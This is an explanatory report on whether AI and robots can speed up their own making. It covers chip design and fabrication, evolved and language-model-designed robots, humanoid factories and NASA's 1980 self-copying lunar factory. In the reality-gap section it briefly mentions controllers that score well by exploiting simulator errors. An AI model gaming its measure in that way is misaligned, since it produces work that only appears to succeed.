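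Commercial chips are also getting quicker to design. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an industry overview on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI and Broadcom got their Jalapeño chip to tape-out in about nine months, instead of the usual 18 to 24. However, this was a joint project between two large companies, and the nine-month total doesn't show how much time AI saved.

### Ricursive Intelligence

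Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, plans to create a loop in which AI designs chips that are then used to build better AI. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the company, reports that Ricursive raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation less than two months after launching.

The founders, Goldie and Mirhoseini, argue that AI methods change every few months but a chip takes years to develop, so new chips are suited to older models. If design were much faster, engineers could adapt the chip and the model to each other. The founders also want to make chip companies "designless". Companies like Nvidia already sell chips without owning a factory, and the founders think others could do so without employing chip designers either.

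Ricursive Intelligence has so far made more visible progress on the model than on the chip. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* announces a language model that cost $32 million to develop and is a variant of the one behind the company's chip-design platform. The company designed the model to run efficiently on Nvidia's existing chips and has not yet adapted the hardware to the model.

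"Designless" companies would depend on factories even more obviously than today's companies do. Krishna and colleagues argue that agents must handle the entire problem, because under Amdahl's law any steps left out would limit the overall speedup. But they count the problem as finished when the layout is ready for tape-out, and much work remains after that before the chip can run AI.

### From layout to chip

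Even Google relies on other companies to get its chips made. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Broadcom designed the eighth-generation TPU for training models and MediaTek designed the version for running finished ones. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, will make both chips using its 2-nanometre process.

Before the chip can be made, its layout must be turned into a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A machine writes the patterns with a beam of electrons, and other machines inspect them for defects. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of one set for TSMC's 2-nanometre process at more than $30 million. A serious bug found afterwards may mean paying for new masks and waiting for new chips, so engineers have good reason to keep reviewing what the agents produce.

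The factory then builds the chip on a wafer of silicon. A lithography machine projects the pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the exposed pattern, add material or implant atoms. The wafer goes through this cycle repeatedly, for more than a thousand steps in all. This takes about three months for an advanced chip, and testing and packaging add more time.

The finest layers of a chip need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that can print with it. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light, and some of the smoothest mirrors in the world direct it onto the wafer. Each machine costs well over $100 million and has about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers.

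Silicon for chip wafers has to be at least 99.9999999% pure, and manufacturers melt it in crucibles made of very pure quartz. Most of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped work in 2024. AI could help to find substitutes, but people would have to mine and purify them, then test them in a factory.

Suppose design takes 24 months, and making and testing the chip takes another six. Krishna and colleagues predict that agents will let teams reach tape-out in three to six months, even for the most complex chips. If design takes four months, the whole cycle shrinks from 30 months to 10, making it three times as fast. Even if agents could design the chip in an afternoon, the cycle would still take six months, making it only five times as fast.

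FPGAs avoid the wait for a new chip to be made, since a new design can run on one the same day. But they are slower than chips made for a single purpose. Verkor's agent designed an encryption circuit for both, and in simulation the single-purpose version handled about four times as much data per second. FPGAs also have to be made in a factory.

### Who works in a chip factory

Moving wafers around a leading chip factory takes hardly any human labour. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry the wafers between machines in sealed pods, and software routes each pod. The machines load the wafers, run programmed recipes and measure many of the results. People shed dust, so manufacturers had a reason to automate this work even when labour was cheap.

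But TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people. Some are designers, managers and salespeople, but many keep the factories running. Technicians clean deposits out of etching chambers, replace worn parts and bring machines back within tolerance. When too many chips on a wafer fail, engineers work out which of a thousand steps went wrong. Suppliers such as ASML also send specialists to install and repair the machines.

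Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that workers have but nobody has written down. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers there who knew how to install the equipment. The company already had the designs, the procedures and several similar factories, but it still had to send experienced technicians from Taiwan. An AI system with access to every company document might have run into the same problem.

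AI can take over the diagnosis sooner than the repairs, because the machines already record huge amounts of data about each wafer. Improving the process is slower. AlphaEvolve can test thousands of programs one after another, but a change to an early manufacturing step takes about three months to test if its effect shows only in the finished chip. Running many wafers at once and measuring them along the way helps engineers a lot, but an experiment that builds on an earlier one still has to wait for its results.

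The Korean press reported in 2023 that Samsung was aiming to run its chip factories without human workers by 2030. Wafer handling is already almost fully automated, so the target depends mainly on automating maintenance, which requires more dexterity than robots have. If Samsung succeeds, AI could design a chip and machines could make it with nobody in the factory, though people elsewhere would still be making the masks, spare parts and silicon.

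## Robot bodies designed by computer

Researchers have used computers to design robot bodies since the 1990s, and have built some of the designs. Before building a robot, engineers can't check its body in software as easily as they can check a chip's logic, because whether the robot can walk depends on how its feet grip the floor and how far its limbs bend under load.

Much of this work uses evolutionary design, which imitates natural selection:

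1. A program generates a population of designs, each with a body and a controller (the instructions that drive its motors).
2. It scores every design, for example on how far the robot travels, either in a simulation or in a real test.
3. It makes new designs by randomly changing the best ones, or by combining parts of two of them.
4. The new designs replace some of the old ones, and the program returns to step 2.

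The program needs no theory of walking, but somebody has to choose which parts it can use and what the score rewards.

### Three printed crawlers

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, wrote a program that designed robots from bars, motors that change a bar's length, and artificial neurons that control the motors. It started with 200 empty designs. A random change might lengthen a bar, add one or connect a neuron to a bar, and the program scored each design by how far it moved in a fixed time. Usually nothing moved for several tens of generations, because a robot needs at least one motor and a network that varies its signal to move. The program ran for 300 to 600 generations and tested about 100,000 designs.

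A commercial 3D printer then made three of the winning designs in 12 to 22 hours each, with the ball joints already in their sockets, and people snapped in standard motors.

| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

The real distances are adjusted for the printed robots' smaller size. Two of the three robots fell far short of their simulated distances because their limbs slipped, which had not happened in the simulation. The robot with the lowest simulated score went farthest in reality, so anyone choosing by simulation would have picked the wrong one.

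Lipson and Pollack called the whole system a primitive replicating robot, and hoped that better printers and simulations might lead to the self-sustaining progress that Moravec called "escape velocity". Their description of the system was generous, since the printer did not make another printer, or even the motors. *Toward Growing Robots*, a later review, points out that the robots could not have been assembled without people.

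### The mother robot

Testing designs as physical robots avoids the errors of simulation. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) used a robot arm, which they called the mother robot, to build and test every design. Each design was a list of up to five building steps. In one step, the arm might turn the half-built robot on its side, pick up a cube and glue it on top. Some cubes were plain wood, and others contained a motor, a battery and a small computer. The arm put the finished robot in a test area, where a camera measured how far it moved in a few seconds.

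The team ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. About 96% of the builds succeeded, and the robots got faster in every experiment. In one, the average speed of the best three rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres a second.

Testing physical robots is slow, so each experiment covered only 100 robots, compared with about 100,000 designs in a run of Lipson and Pollack's program. People also had to pull each robot apart after its test and clean off the glue so that the arm could reuse the cubes.

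The arm also limited the designs. It could not grip a robot heavier than 550 grams, so a design could have no more than three motorized cubes. In the last experiment, a person steadied robots that would otherwise have toppled over during construction, and the bodies became more varied. A machine that has to build its own designs can use only those it can assemble, so making it better at building would also improve its designs.

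### Thirty seconds on a laptop

Most of the designs that evolution tests are dead ends, because its changes are random. In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues replaced the random changes with calculated ones. Their simulator works backwards from the robot's speed to calculate how each part of the body affected it, then adjusts all the parts at once in ways that should make the robot faster.

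The program started with a block of virtual rubber containing 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the robot could travel half its length every second. In 100 runs from different random starts, the robots averaged 0.45 body lengths a second, and the program consistently produced legs, though nobody had programmed it to. Josh Bongard, one of the researchers, says in the University of Vermont's *Instant evolution* that the alternative was to run a program for two weeks on a supercomputer.

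Making the robot took much more human work than designing it. The researchers printed moulds, cast the body in two halves from silicone, sealed the halves together and connected an outside air supply to inflate the muscles. Lipson and Pollack's robots had slipped because the real floor did not match the simulated one. Matthews and colleagues avoided this mismatch by coating the floor and the robot with cornstarch. They also put rails on either side to keep the robot straight, although it could manage without them. The robot moved significantly farther than one with a random body, so the design worked on the coated floor.

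Sam Kriegman, who worked on that project, has since helped develop tougher robots. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) describes them as the first evolved robots to set foot outdoors. A program determines how to combine identical legs, each with its own motor, battery and computer. People designed the leg, though, and according to *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), they also bolt the legs together by hand. Good modules make the program's task easier because human engineers have already solved its hardest parts.

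### Parts that assemble themselves

A robot that could join its own parts would not need a robotic arm or a person to assemble it. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built motorized bars that stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and connect through magnets at their ends. Under their rules, a robot could take in energy and more bars but could not get help from any other kind of machine.

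Six robotic bars crawled into two shapes, a triangle and a three-pointed star. The shapes merged, dropped off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick, and moved down a slope about two-thirds faster with it. In another test, a robot dropped a bar with a dead battery and replaced it.

This was self-assembly but not automatic design. People chose the shapes and built the ramp and ledge, and an operator controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment. Folding the tetrahedron was so hard that the team adjusted the ramp during 37 attempts while the operator learned to do it. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the bars often formed flat shapes but never a tetrahedron.

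Each bar also contains more than $200 of bought materials. The robots did some of the assembly but supplied none of the parts.

### Why good designs fail in reality

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated environment and the real one. Most simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid and simplify contact between surfaces. They rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops under load and weakens the motors. A controller trained in simulation may score well by exploiting these errors.

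The more designs a program tries, the more chances it has to find one that works only in simulation. Suppose one design in a thousand can really walk, and the simulator passes all of these but also wrongly passes 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 designs, it will pass 100 good ones and 999 bad ones. If people build all the designs that pass, about nine in ten of the robots will fail, even though the simulator is right 99% of the time, because good designs are so rare.

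Engineers can often correct a simulator of an existing robot by comparing its predictions with real runs. This helps less in automatic design, because the program keeps generating bodies that nobody has built.

In the 1990s, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested an early suggestion in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, which was to validate the simulation carefully and add the right amount of random noise. A design that needs the friction to be exactly right will then fail some of its simulated tests. But noise helps only if the simulator is already roughly right, and Lipson and Pollack's robots still slipped although they used noise too.

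### Robots designed by language models

Unlike evolution, language models can draw on a large body of writing about engineering. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, asked four models to design a small robot gorilla. The researchers gave the models a picture, a choice of motors and examples of how to fit parts together, then ran 23 checks on each design, such as whether the screws could be reached and whether the limbs would collide. GPT-6 Astra passed 15 of the checks and GPT-5.5 passed 4. In one of the failed designs, the forearm ran through the back leg. People corrected the remaining faults, then printed and assembled the gorilla, which could perform movements that an AI agent had taught it in simulation.

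*Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) reports on three flexible robots that a language model designed and people printed. The robots did meaningful tasks in reality, but the simulator had allowed their tendons to pass through parts of the body, which real cables cannot do.

In *RoboBuilder*, the most thorough test so far, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents a stock of about 3,000 toy-brick-style parts, motors and the option of one 3D-printed part, and asked them to design robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a seesaw and a rope. The first 15 designs that passed in simulation all failed on the real course, in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears worked loose.

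An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator. It asked people for measurements, which showed that one kind of pin held less than a fifth as firmly as the simulator had assumed. It also compared videos of real runs with simulated ones. With the improved simulator, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality. The rate was 77% at the easiest level and 42% at the hardest.

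The agents also learned from individual failures. In one video, a robot's spoked wheels spun uselessly against a ridge. Its agent lowered the friction in the simulator until the simulated robot failed in the same way, then designed a robot with a different drive, which got across. After one round of such redesigns, the success rate at the two easier levels rose from 73% to 93%. However, the agents had just watched their robots fail on the same course, so this doesn't show that their next designs would be better from the start.

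The agents passed 98% of the easiest tasks when they could use a printed part, while evolutionary search passed none with the same number of simulations, 30 per task. That limit put evolutionary search at a disadvantage, since Lipson and Pollack's program had used about 100,000. But even with 300 per task, evolutionary search passed no more than a fifth of the easiest tasks, so the agents' knowledge of engineering was clearly a large advantage.

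They did much worse when they had to design one robot for all ten obstacles. None of these robots crossed more than six, because the obstacles require conflicting features, such as a narrow body for the bridge and high clearance for the bumps. The universal robot that Moravec wanted would involve the same kind of compromise over many more tasks.

The researchers built all 135 robots by hand in an estimated 240 hours, or about 1.8 hours each. At that rate, one person working full-time would need more than eleven years to build the 12,774 different robots that the agents had simulated. Automatic design will therefore depend on simulators until machines can build prototypes quickly.

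The designs were also needlessly hard to build. A typical successful robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the simplest one that could do the same job. The score did not reward the agents for making robots easy to assemble.

### Who supplied the rest

| Project | Designer of the body | Motors and electronics | Assembly | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipson and Pollack | Evolutionary program | Standard motors and a small computer | 3D printer, then people | Distance |
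| Brodbeck and colleagues | Evolutionary program | Inside cubes that people designed | Robot arm, with some human help | Speed |
| Matthews and colleagues | Program that calculates improvements | Outside air supply and valve | People | Speed |
| Wyder and colleagues | People | Inside bars that people designed | The bars, under human control | Forming the chosen shape |
| Li and colleagues | Language model, with human corrections | Motors from a list that people supplied | People | 23 checks and chosen movements |
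| Nehme and colleagues | Language models | Stock that people supplied | People | Crossing an obstacle |

People chose the measure of success every time, and no robot made a motor or a circuit.

Machines have since made some progress with the circuits. In *JARVIS*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent for a circuit board that would filter out the hum of mains electricity. The agent set its own target of cutting the hum to a hundredth of its original strength or less, and designed a board to meet it. After a person approved the plan, the agent built and tested the board in 2 hours 39 minutes without human help, using a robot arm, a circuit printer and a machine that places components. The board cut the hum to about a 340th of its original strength. The agent also worked out why the board differed slightly from its design, then drew an improved version and simulated building it.

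This agent designed, built and tested the filter and set the numerical target, although a filter is a simple circuit and people still supplied the machines, the silver ink and the components. Before the agent used any material, a rehearsal in simulation exposed a flaw in the test plan that would have made it reject a good board.

### The robots design nothing

Lipson and Pollack's robots improved for hundreds of generations, but each generation was only a batch of designs, and the same program made every batch. Likewise, a program running on an ordinary desktop computer designed the mother robot's offspring, and none of the offspring ever designed or built anything.

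Moravec's fourth-generation robot was supposed to design a smarter successor, which would also be a better designer. A robot that evolves to crawl faster is no better at designing robots, because it is selected only for crawling. To make evolution recursive in this sense, researchers would have to let each robot design others and keep the robots whose offspring were the best designers. Robots made of a few motors and a timer can't design others.

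*When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) comes somewhat closer to robots that design their successors. It describes a language model that designs robot bodies and, after each round of simulated tests, writes rules about which body shapes work and why. The model uses these rules to design the next bodies, and rules from small designs also helped it with larger ones. The results of earlier designs improve the model's notes, but the model itself does not change, and the simulated robots contribute only their test scores.

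The designer may not need to be inside the robot's body. Moravec expected robots to carry their own reasoning programs, but a robot today can send a design problem to a language model in a data centre. The model and the robots could then improve each other if the robots helped produce a better model.

Robots don't yet help improve the models that design them. GPT-6 Astra designed a much better robot gorilla than GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had trained a better model, without any help from the robots. To contribute, robots would have to do some of the work that the next model depends on, such as assembling servers, maintaining chip factories or building more robots to do these jobs.

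## Robots working in robot factories

Moravec expected robots to be cheap because other robots would assemble them. FANUC, a Japanese company that makes robot arms for factories, has been working towards this for more than forty years. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) described a new FANUC factory where many robots assembled motors, which robot arms need at every joint. More recently, several makers of humanoids have promised that their robots will help build more humanoids.

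### What "unattended" means at FANUC

FANUC has its headquarters at the foot of Mount Fuji, where GE counted 20 factories and more than 2,700 robots. When visitors on a tour spotted one worker carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment, they all turned from the machines to stare at him.

Industrial Automation India reports that FANUC's production lines can run unattended for up to 30 days. FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* makes a more modest claim, that the machines that cut parts for its robots can run without people for long hours, including nights and weekends.

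Robots and other machines do nearly all the work on some components:

- **Motor parts:** FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant that automates everything from supplying the metal to shipping the finished shafts and flanges.
- **Amplifiers, which feed current to the motors:** Robots do every step, from mounting the circuit boards to testing.
- **Cabinets for the robots' controllers:** Robots cut, bend, weld and paint the sheet metal in a building that opened in 2000, as FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* explains.

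Machines carry FANUC's finished robot arms to a test area and run them continuously to check them, but the company doesn't say that machines do all the assembly. People still help to build its machine tools, which cut the metal parts that go into robots. They assemble the spindles of its drilling machines and heavy parts on its moulding and wire-cutting machines alongside collaborative robots, which are arms designed to work safely next to people.

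To run without people, a factory has to recover from small problems on its own. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes 13 groups of equipment, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A robot uses a camera to find a piece of metal, then grips it and loads it into a machine. If the camera fails to find the piece, the system tries again instead of stopping.

Suppose a robot loads a part every five minutes for 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning, and the camera misses one part in 100. If every miss stopped the work, the robot would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting through all 720 parts. If the camera can try three times for each part, and one miss doesn't make the next more likely, the robot's chance of finishing is better than 99.9%.

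Retrying a failed operation won't sharpen a worn cutting tool or mend a leaking hose. Industrial Automation India lists preventive maintenance, programming and supervision as the jobs that people keep. An unattended factory is a bit like a dishwasher, which runs by itself but still needs somebody to choose the programme, clean the filter and replace the pump.

FANUC's engineers also arrange the work around the robots, for example by fitting them with different fingers for different parts. Humanoid makers hope to make such adjustments unnecessary.

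### Humanoids that build humanoids

In March 2025, the Californian company Figure announced BotQ, a factory for humanoid robots. In *BotQ*, Figure promised that humanoids would start helping to build other humanoids there before the end of the year. They would assemble important components and carry goods between workstations, so the factory wouldn't need bulky conveyors.

In April 2026 Figure published a detailed account of the factory, which had more than 150 workstations and had produced over 350 Figure 03 robots and more than 9,000 actuators (the motor units that move the joints). Figure said the finished robots went to research, data collection, housework and the development of commercial uses. It did not mention any humanoids working on the production line. There may have been some, but if Figure had kept such an eye-catching promise, it would have had good reason to say so.

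Other machines help build Figure's robots. One robot picks up, scans and tests every battery cell, and an automatic dispenser greases the gearboxes more accurately than a person with a grease gun. These are ordinary factory machines of the kind FANUC has used for decades.

Figure also said it had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour, but it had demonstrated the faster pace without sustaining it. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November. That is about 650 robots in six months, or three to four a day. Even one an hour around the clock would come to 8,760 a year, fewer than the 12,000 Figure had said its first line could make.

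Ensuring quality also takes human work. In April, a little over 80% of Figure's robots passed their final tests the first time, and somebody had to diagnose and fix the rest.

Figure's humanoid robots are known to have done more work in a car factory than in Figure's own factory. In February 2025 the company's chief executive, Brett Adcock, spoke of a "fleet" of them at BMW's plant in South Carolina. BMW told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a Figure robot there had worked only outside production hours, practising picking up and placing parts. The robots later did real work, loading more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds, according to Sacra's *Figure's Vertical Integration Enables Rapid Iteration*. The electronics in the forearm and wrist were a weak point, so Figure redesigned the wrist.

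In June 2026 BMW gave Figure 03 a different job. Küstür (2026) reports in *BMW’nin yeni fabrika çalışanı Figure 03 robotu oldu* that the robot takes jumbled parts out of large containers and places them on trolleys in the order the assembly line needs. A vehicle then tows the trolleys to the line, where people fit the parts to the cars.

Tesla builds its Optimus humanoid much faster than Figure builds its robots. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Most of these robots went to testing, training and data collection. The ones in Tesla's factories worked under supervision in tightly controlled areas, and people had programmed them for specific tasks. Tesla had also moved workers and engineers from its car lines to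 the robot programme, so people, not robots, were learning to build Optimus.

In October Tesla announced that it had begun production on a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million Optimus robots a year. 东方财富网's *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (2026) quotes the company's claim that these were its first production-quality robots. But 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that Tesla's quarterly report gave no figures for Optimus's output or capacity. Elon Musk told investors that reaching the full rate of about 20,000 a week would take at least a year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk expected deliveries to other companies to begin around the end of 2027, once Tesla had made sure that the robots would not wear out after a month.

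The most explicit promise came from Apptronik and Jabil (2025). Jabil, a contract manufacturer, would make Apptronik's Apollo humanoids, and new Apollos would work on Jabil's production lines, "paving the way for Apollo to build Apollo". Most of the planned jobs were simple, such as inspecting and sorting parts, collecting them into kits and delivering them to the line, but they also included putting together small assemblies.

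Reports from 2026 describe other uses for Apollos. In NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026), they help people build Mercedes-Benz cars. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a new version that collects training data in Texas. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports a plan to put Apollos in warehouses over four years if trials succeed.

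Chinese companies made most of the world's humanoids in 2025. AgiBot, in Shanghai, had built 5,000 robots by that December. Its robots and those of UBTech, in Shenzhen, load parts and move boxes in car and electronics factories. UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. Such a robot could still be useful in a factory that never closes, since at 40% of human speed it does as much in 20 hours as a person does in eight.

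| Company | Reported by November 2026 | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 1,000 Figure 03 robots built; sorting parts at BMW | Humanoids helping to build humanoids; 12,000 robots a year |
| Tesla | Several hundred robots a week; supervised work in its own factories | 20,000 a week; deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 |
| Apptronik | Helping people in Mercedes-Benz factories; collecting training data | Apollos on the line that builds Apollos; up to 1,000 in warehouses |
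| UBTech | Stacking boxes at 30 to 50% of human productivity | Higher productivity at more tasks |

Neither Figure nor Tesla has published the share of a humanoid's assembly that other humanoids do, or how often people have to step in. Almost all the jobs in the middle column are fetching, sorting and loading, which supply an assembly line but don't put anything together, so humanoids' share of assembly is probably close to zero. That could change quickly, since Tesla alone plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising tasks in its "Optimus Academy".

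### What goes into a humanoid

A long process precedes final assembly. Musk says an Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and other factories make many of them. The table shows roughly how manufacturers usually divide the work.

| Part | What machines mostly do | What skilled people mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Frame and covers | Mould, cast and stamp the pieces | Make, adjust and repair the moulds |
| Actuators | Wind the motors' coils, press the parts together | Set up the winding machines, trace faults |
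| Gears | Cut and grind the teeth | Correct errors of a few thousandths of a millimetre |
| Magnets | Mill, press and bake rare-earth powder | Adjust the recipe and the furnace |
| Sensors | Make the camera and motion-sensing chips | Attach and calibrate force and touch sensors |
| Battery | Make and test the cells | Keep the cell factory running, connect the pack |
| Computer | Place and solder the chips | Maintain the chip factory |
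| Wiring | Cut the wires, attach the connectors | Bundle the cables and thread them through the body |
| Hands | Make the tiny motors and gears | Fit the tendons and skin, adjust the fingers |

The battery and the computer need the least new automation, because the car and phone industries already make similar parts by the million. Figure built 99.3% of its battery packs correctly the first time, but only a little over 80% of its whole robots.

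Cables are hard for robots to handle because they bend differently each time they're picked up. Car makers have been automating their factories for sixty years, but people still assemble most of a car's wiring by hand. A humanoid robot has cables running through dozens of moving joints.

Hands combine most of these problems in a small space. On Tesla's October call, an Optimus engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts of the hardware and that there were still doubts about whether its custom gears were reliable. Musk said the fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and that robots can't heal as human skin does. A month earlier, The Information had reported that the hands were fragile, that parts were misaligned on the assembly line and that suppliers couldn't maintain quality at high volumes.

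Engineers can also eliminate some of the labour of building a robot, rather than automate it. Figure redesigned its robot so that one part would often replace several, leaving fewer parts to join. It also stopped cutting so many parts from solid metal. Some parts that took more than a week each on a cutting machine now take less than 20 seconds in a steel mould. But each mould requires skilled toolmakers, and a new version of the robot may need new moulds.

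### Twelve per cent of the labour

If robots do take over most of the final assembly, the share of the labour they supply will depend on how much of the labour is in final assembly. The shares below are illustrative and count only the hours that people work today.

| Stage | Share of all labour | Share of the stage that robots do | Labour that robots supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final assembly | 15% | 80% | 12% |
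| Assembling actuators, hands and other modules | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Making the parts | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Materials, energy and transport | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **12%** |

The company could truthfully say that robots do 80% of its robot assembly, even though people still do 88% of the total work of making the robots. If a robot used to take 1,000 hours of human labour, it would now take 880, so the same number of people could make about 14% more robots. Even if robots did all the final assembly, the same number of people could make only about 18% more.

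The robots on the line also need maintenance. If technicians spend 30 hours on them for every new robot the factory makes, the saving falls from 120 hours to 90. Figure has had to develop its own system for servicing its robots, and procedures for upgrades and recalls.

Progress in the earlier stages would matter more. If robots also did 40% of the module assembly and 20% of the work of making parts, they would supply 29% of the labour. But each stage involves different jobs, so a robot that can fit a finished arm to a torso may not be able to grind the gears inside the arm.

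### Paying to automate the rest

Apptronik and Jabil describe the process as a flywheel. Mass production and simpler designs make robots cheaper, so more customers buy them, and robots working in the factory help to make even more. On this view, the small share of labour that robots supply today hardly matters, because a large market will attract the money to automate the work people still do.

Higher volume makes production cheaper. Suppose cutting a robot part from metal costs $200, while moulding it costs $2 plus $100,000 for the mould. The mould would be a waste of money for a company that makes 50 robots, but it would pay for itself after about 505. Adcock says that a Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor. If so, the cycle of rising volume and falling costs has already started, though the savings Figure has described come from better design and moulding, not from humanoids working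 on the production line.

Investors are also funding robot makers before robots have become cheap. Figure has more than $2 billion in cash. Tesla has already installed the "vast majority" of its line for making a million robots a year, although it is still changing the robot's design (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

Investors have less reason to pay for automating the last few jobs. Suppose it costs $5 million to automate a step. The investment pays for itself in a year if it replaces 100 people who each earn $50,000 a year, but takes 50 years if it replaces only two. A company that wants to make money will therefore usually stop before it has automated everything.

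FANUC makes its own robots, has some of the world's most experienced automation engineers, and was using robots to assemble motors by 1983. Yet it still has people assembling spindles. Either those jobs are very hard to automate or automating them wouldn't save enough money.

If a $30,000 general-purpose humanoid could learn those two people's job from a few demonstrations, nobody would need to spend $5 million on special equipment, and even very small jobs would be worth automating. This is the best reason to think that humanoids could automate more than FANUC's arms have. But it depends on robots learning new jobs with very little engineering, and Tesla still has to program the robots in its factories for each task.

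The money would also have to reach the suppliers. According to a transcript of a Tesla earnings call, Musk told investors that "there is no supply chain" for Optimus, so the company had to create one or make the parts itself. Figure has had to vet hundreds of suppliers. A robot with 10,000 parts can't be finished until all of them arrive. A booming robot market might persuade a maker of miniature gears to build a fully automated plant, but that plant would still need grinding machines, hardened steel and lubricants from companies that employ people and sell very little to robot makers.

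## NASA's plan for a lunar factory that copies itself

Over ten weeks in the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a lunar factory that would dig up its own raw materials and build copies of itself. A robot factory on Earth can buy whatever it can't make, but one on the Moon would have to make everything itself or wait for a rocket. Moravec had already imagined such factories in the asteroids, but the team tried to work out what one would contain and how much it would weigh.

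### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The team built on the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown in the 1940s that a machine could in principle copy itself. Self-copying had seemed to pose a logical problem, because a machine that builds a copy of itself from instructions needs a complete description of itself. The instructions are part of the machine, so they would have to contain a description of themselves, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on forever.

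In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann escaped the regress by using the instructions in two different ways. His machine has four parts:

- **A constructor**, which builds any machine from a description of it.
- **A copier**, which duplicates instructions without following them.
- **A controller**, which switches the other two on and off.
- **The instructions**, which describe the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not themselves.

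To make a copy, the machine goes through three steps:

1. The constructor follows the instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the instructions.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and sets it loose.

A workshop with a manual and a photocopier could do the same. The manual has to explain how to build the workshop, including the photocopier, but not how to write the manual, because the photocopier can copy it. Living cells work similarly, following their genes to make proteins and copying the genes when they divide.

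Keeping the instructions separate also lets offspring be better than their parents. Suppose the instructions describe a fifth part, such as a drill, that plays no role in copying. If somebody improves the description of the drill, the next machine will get the better drill and a copy of the new description, and so will all its descendants. Sharpening the parent's own drill would not improve the offspring's. In later lectures, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann pointed out that random changes to the description of the constructor, copier or controller would usually leave the next generation unable to reproduce.

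He also thought that a machine above a certain size could build others as complicated as itself or more so. Only below that size would machines have to get simpler from one generation to the next, as a lathe is more complicated than the bolts it makes. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but had no good estimate. He did not show that successive generations of machines would become more efficient.

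Von Neumann's machine floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of girders, switches, artificial muscles and welding devices, and he ignored its energy supply. He admitted that by taking the parts for granted he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. The NASA team also had to work out where the parts would come from.

### A hundred-ton seed

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) proposes landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions. Robots would spend a year unpacking it into a round factory 120 metres across. In another year of work, the factory would produce 100 tons of its own components, enough for a second factory. It would work like this:

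1. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs.
2. Mining robots dig up soil around the edge and bring it in.
3. The chemical sector separates the soil into minerals and uses acid to extract the elements.
4. The fabrication sector casts parts, mostly from aluminium and magnesium, and finishes them with lasers.
5. The assembly sector puts the parts together and inspects the results. Mobile robots then install the new machines or use them for repairs.

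A roof of solar cells would cover the whole factory and supply about 1.7 megawatts.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
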